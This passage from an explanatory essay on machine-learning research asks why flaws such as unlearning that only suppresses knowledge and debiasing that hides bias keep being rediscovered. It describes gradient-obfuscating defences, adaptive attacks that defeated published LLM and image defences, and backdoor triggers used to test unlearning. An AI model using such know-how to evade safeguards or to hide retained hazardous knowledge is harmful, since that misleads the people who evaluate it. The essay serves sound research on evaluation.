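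Researchers in both fields probably also knew that a good score can mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers write about unsuitable fairness metrics, and safety researchers about inflated benchmark scores. But they could know this without having to add a harder test to their own papers.

### Newcomers and short reading lists

Many of the people working on these questions by 2023 had not been in the field in 2019. *AI Safety for Everyone* found that the number of safety papers had been growing since 2016. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 78% of the 20,690 authors appeared on only one paper. That figure includes established researchers from other fields as well as newcomers, but it shows that few of the authors had a long record in safety or ethics.

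Newcomers rely on introductions to learn what to read, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. A student who started there would miss *Lipstick on a Pig*, most of the debate about what probes can prove, and the first relearning tests on models made to forget faces.

Two papers from 2024 cite warnings that Jain and colleagues left out in 2023. If short reading lists were the main reason for the omissions, the older papers should disappear from later work whatever their subject, and the gaps should widen as the field grows. The five reference lists don't follow that pattern. Rapid growth may have affected people who built new methods more than those who tested them, but there are too few papers here to tell.

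### Good reasons to test again

A researcher who knew the debiasing result could still have doubted that it applied to a large language model, which is far more complex than a set of fixed word vectors. Such doubts had a precedent. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that critics soon found that some interesting properties of word embeddings were unrelated to how programs using them behaved.

Researchers who repeated the test also learned things that nobody could have worked out from the 2019 paper. Deeb and Roger learned which kinds of facts are easiest to recover, and Luo and colleagues learned how long an unused ability lasts.

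But someone who retests an old result because it may not carry over would normally cite it, and Jain and colleagues did not. Caution also explains only why people repeated the experiments, not why others claimed success without them. If nobody knew whether hidden information would survive in a new kind of model, developers should have looked for it before announcing that it was gone.

Robert K. Merton, an American sociologist of science, would have found the repetition unremarkable. In 1922, two other sociologists listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently more than once. Merton (1963) observed that scholars of many kinds had repeatedly noticed such "multiples", so the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an online account of his work, quotes his bolder hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are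 in principle multiples". Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, were still unknown when he died, and later scientists made them again. If Merton was right, a discovery that only one person makes needs a special explanation.

Several of the results came in clusters, as one would expect on Merton's view. The results on word embeddings and on forgotten faces both date from 2019, and at least four studies of weaknesses in unlearned language models appeared in late 2024. Once suitable models and methods were available, several teams were likely to try the same thing.

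His hypothesis is hard to refute, since anyone can say that a discovery made only once would eventually have been made by someone else. It also fits simultaneous discoveries better than a repeat four years after publication, when a search could in principle have turned up the earlier result. Still, it leaves less repetition to blame on a fault in the field.

### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the repeated mistake is that developers controlled their own tests. No other explanation predicts weak tests in papers that had already cited the warnings. But the evidence is a pattern of behaviour, which habit or cost may partly explain.

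The separation between research communities is the second-strongest explanation. It best accounts for the missing citations before 2024, and the split among interpretability researchers makes it more credible. The co-authorship figures add less support than their size suggests. Closer contact might have led Jain and colleagues to credit earlier work, but they would probably have run much the same experiments.

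Reasonable caution ranks third because it explains much of the retesting from 2024 onwards but none of the premature claims. Different vocabulary ranks fourth. One good example supports it, but the long repetition within unlearning counts against it. Rapid growth is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and the reference lists don't clearly support it. The narrow wording of the 2019 result has the least support, since none of the five papers cited the broader advice published a year earlier.

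## What would make such a negative result carry over to new work?

Developers who control their own tests can read a warning, cite it and still choose a test their method is likely to pass. How much a negative result changes their work depends partly on the form researchers keep it in, because some forms leave the next person much more to do.

### From a single paper to a rule

| Form | Example | What the next researcher must do | Effect |
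|---|---|---|---|
| Paper about one method | Gonen and Goldberg on word embeddings | Find it, see that it applies elsewhere, devise a suitable test | New debiasing methods, some by the same people; one sentence in a safety paper |
| General statement | Elazar and Goldberg's advice to train a separate classifier | Work out what it means for a different kind of model | No citation in the five later reference lists |
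| Reusable test | Relearning, as Golatkar and colleagues used it | Run it and choose a fair comparison | Deeb and Roger adapted it; some developers now run it before publishing |
| Theorem | LEACE's result on linear probes | Check that the assumptions hold | More exact claims about linear erasure |
| Rule of review | A compulsory recovery test | Comply | Still only a proposal |

The relearning test has probably changed practice more than anything else in the table. A researcher can run it without knowing who devised it, and it gives a number that others can compare across methods. A theorem is harder to dispute, but it covers only the cases someone has proved.

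*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, tries to improve the tests used to judge unlearning. It reports that the usual measures tend to reflect a model's surface behaviour. The researchers tested a range of measures under several kinds of attack and kept the most robust. They also found a way to restore an unlearned model's performance on material it was not meant to forget, so they could compare methods on forgetting alone.

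But once a test is standard, developers can adjust their methods to pass it. Researchers who study adversarial examples have already had this problem.

### Defences that hid a weakness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, such as a photograph that still looks like a cat to us but that the classifier labels a truck. Researchers have been proposing defences against such inputs for more than a decade.

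A tester usually finds such an image by calculating how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, then changing the pixels in the direction that increases it. A defence can make this calculation useless without making the classifier more reliable. Suppose it rounds every pixel before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the calculation gives no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change would still fool the classifier. The defence hides the weakness from the usual test, much as gradient ascent hides knowledge from the usual questions.

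Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images and defeated them all. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the alterations were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed alterations to evade it, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences that ICLR had just accepted. Seven depended on making the tester's calculation useless. Better-designed attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. They also listed five warning signs of a hidden weakness. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when the tester may change the image without limit, which should be enough to fool any classifier. They cautioned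 that the list might not cover every case.

In 2019, many of the same people published guidelines for testing defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of what a tester is trying to estimate:

E[max of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ with *D*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*]

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and *x*′ an altered version. *L* is the error of the classifier *f*, *D* measures how far the altered image is from the original, *ε* limits that distance, and E averages over images. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so testers report the worst error their attack finds. A weak attack finds a smaller error, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Recovery tests for unlearning have the same limitation.

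In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask developers to state what an attacker knows and can do, to design attacks against their own defence, and to release their code and trained models. They also include a long checklist, which they describe as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and knew that some of the strongest defences did not.

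*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers tested almost no defences with purpose-built attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, they got past every one. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen deliberately disrupted the tester's calculation, two years after the paper that had exposed this weakness. Because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

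Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers were treating the five warning signs from 2018 as a pass-or-fail test, which gave them false confidence. One defence, which adds random noise inside the network, showed none of the signs. In one experiment, it raised a network's accuracy under a standard attack from 65.4% to 70.3%, but under an attack that averaged out the noise, accuracy was 62.7%, lower than without the defence.

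*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack as well as the defence. The tester sets up a case in which a fooling image is certain to exist, and an attack that doesn't find it is too weak. Deeb and Roger's check with withheld birthdays served the same purpose for unlearning.

A published norm was therefore not enough to make the tests reliable or to produce defences that worked, but it did help researchers tell the few good defences from the rest. One of the two ICLR 2018 defences that did not hide their gradients was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the few approaches that hold up, along with defences backed by mathematical proofs. Both have serious limits. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and the proofs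 typically cover only the smallest of the changes that people can't see.

The norm also had less influence once researchers turned to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the earlier lessons "seem to have been overlooked", and they defeated 12 defences, most of which had originally appeared almost unbeatable. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the new problems are also harder to define and test.

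Independent testing may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outsiders had defeated more than 50 published defences, but predicts fewer such studies of language models because the tests take so much computing power. That would be a serious loss for unlearning research, where outsiders found most of the failures.

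### Where researchers publish negative results

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) began in 2020, and its seventh meeting was scheduled for October 2026 in Budapest, alongside EMNLP, a large computational linguistics conference. The organisers invite evidence that a common measure is misleading, or that a method still produces what it was designed to avoid. *Lipstick on a Pig* would have fitted both descriptions. The 2025 programme included a paper asking whether common measures of bias capture the harm that language models do when they influence who gets what.

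The workshop is small. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists 15 to 26 papers a year for it from 2020 to 2025, and the 2025 proceedings had 52 authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025.

For 2026, the organisers planned to ask each accepted paper's authors to name the work that reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it. This might help a correction reach the people who use a method, but it would do less for researchers in another field who rely on the same assumption.

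A second series, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, also dates from 2020. Its organisers want to keep teams from "retracing unproductive paths", and they change the theme with each edition. Blaas, DCosta and colleagues ran one at ICLR in April 2026 on the shortcomings of large language models. Koo, Brbic and colleagues have organised another, on AI in biology, for NeurIPS on 11 December. Changing the theme brings in new people, but related results may end up scattered across editions.

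Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, proposed giving such work a place at the main conferences. They point out that journals can correct or retract a flawed paper, while conferences generally leave this to the paper's authors. Critiques that appear elsewhere may get little attention. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples had 2% as many citations as the paper, though this is a single example and may not be typical.

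Schaeffer and colleagues preferred "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible while the conclusion people draw from it is wrong. For example, anyone who repeated the original measurement of the 2016 debiasing method would have got the same reassuring result.

No major conference appears to have adopted the proposed track by December 2026, but NeurIPS now lets authors submit main-track papers under the heading "Negative Results". NeurIPS (2026) sets a high bar for the significance and originality of these papers. One of the two it gives as examples proves that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Another confirmation that unlearning leaves knowledge behind might not be original enough.

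The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched in 2018, is now also an official NeurIPS track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations as well as failures, so the track suits replications better. But a paper must first be accepted by the journal *TMLR*, and it won't appear in the conference proceedings. It must also concern work published since 2025, which rules out the early debiasing methods and the Harry Potter model. The conference opens on 6 December, so it is too early to judge the effect of either change.

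Leading machine-learning conferences published both the 2018 study of defences and the finding that rounding can reverse unlearning, so a lack of places to publish doesn't explain much of this history. New venues would help more with results that nobody writes up. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who discovered that the comparison behind a new training method was unfair, but only posted about it on Twitter because the field wouldn't value a paper on it.

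### Rules for writing "removed"

Other proposals concern what developers may claim. Yoon, Jun and No want every paper on unlearning to name the guarantee it offers, as Deeb and Roger had recommended. Naming the guarantee takes no computing power, but a developer who writes "suppresses" instead of "removes" may find it harder to impress reviewers. Yoon, Jun and No would accept a compromise that keeps "unlearning" as a general term and adds labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each label has its own standard of evidence.

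Stating whether a method is claimed to suppress information or remove it would help readers who might otherwise confuse the two. It wouldn't catch an honest mistake, because a developer who wrongly believes that a method removes information will say that it does.

Comparing the model with a retrained reference is a stricter requirement. Yoon, Jun and No let researchers compare either the models' weights or their behaviour. Comparing behaviour is easier, but it can miss suppression. Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual model would have passed a behavioural comparison, although it relearned Korean much faster than its reference.

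The retraining is the most demanding part. Yoon, Jun and No allow an easier substitute, but a poor one can mislead, as the partly retrained classifier did in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Social bias has no agreed reference to compare against.

Researchers can check an unlearning method without retraining by using deliberately corrupted data. They add training examples that make a model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain trigger appears, and then use the method to try to undo the examples' effect. They know that a model trained without those examples wouldn't misbehave in this way. Yoon, Jun and No cite experiments with several kinds of corruption and several types of model, in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the misbehaviour. The check can't show whether a method would work on ordinary data, whose effects are harder to identify.

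The third proposal is to require a recovery test before a paper can say "removed". Of the three, this seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, because it takes little computing power to round a model's weights, fine-tune it on ten harmless passages or train a new classifier on a set of word vectors.

Relearning tests also need a control. Deeb and Roger's method provides one for unrelated facts, but for skills or stereotypes a tester may need a comparison model that was never trained on the material, which would again require retraining.

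Passing a recovery test would show only that one attempt at recovery had failed, and developers could design methods to pass that test. For example, Jung and colleagues' method for image classifiers withstood relearning but would fail a comparison with a retrained reference model.

Outsiders therefore need to be able to try their own attacks. Carlini and colleagues mention that rebuilding the defences for the 2018 study took five times as long as testing them. With working copies from the developers, the job might have taken a sixth of the time. Publishing a model that may still contain hazardous knowledge is risky, though, so in AI safety it might be better to give selected testers private access.

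Reviewers could enforce a minimum version of the rule with little extra work. NeurIPS authors already complete a checklist, and it could ask whether a paper that claims removal reports a recovery test and what comparison the test used. But given what happened with the five warning signs, reviewers should not treat a "yes" as sufficient.

### The case for discovering it again

Repeatedly discovering the same flaw may be less wasteful than it looks, because most recovery tests need few resources and each new setting needs its own measurements. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so someone who had read about the first twelve would still have had to work out how to test the last.

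Replication is also becoming easier to automate. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* gives AI coding agents instructions for reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference. This could catch many errors, but an agent would have to run a different test from the developer's to expose suppression, because repeating the same weak test will probably give the same reassuring result.

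If researchers had a duty to search the old literature, it could take them a great deal of time. Spending one minute on each of the 102,329 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected would take a researcher around 43 working weeks of 40 hours. Keyword searches narrow down the papers, but not reliably.

Researchers can also take old negative results too seriously. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which reports that another defence failed, points out that adversarial training came from returning to ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. If researchers had treated the early failures as final, they might have missed one of the few defences that work.

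These are good arguments for letting people retest a known problem without first reading everything about it, but they are a weaker defence of what happened here. When researchers don't cite earlier results, it is harder for readers to see that the same problem has appeared in word embeddings, image classifiers and chatbots. Many of the tests also came only after developers had announced that their methods worked, when other people might already have been relying on them.

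A developer can usually run a recovery test in much less time than it takes to search several fields for warnings. The test can expose the flaw even if the developer has never heard of Gonen and Goldberg. The developer also already has the model and code, which outsiders would have to rebuild.
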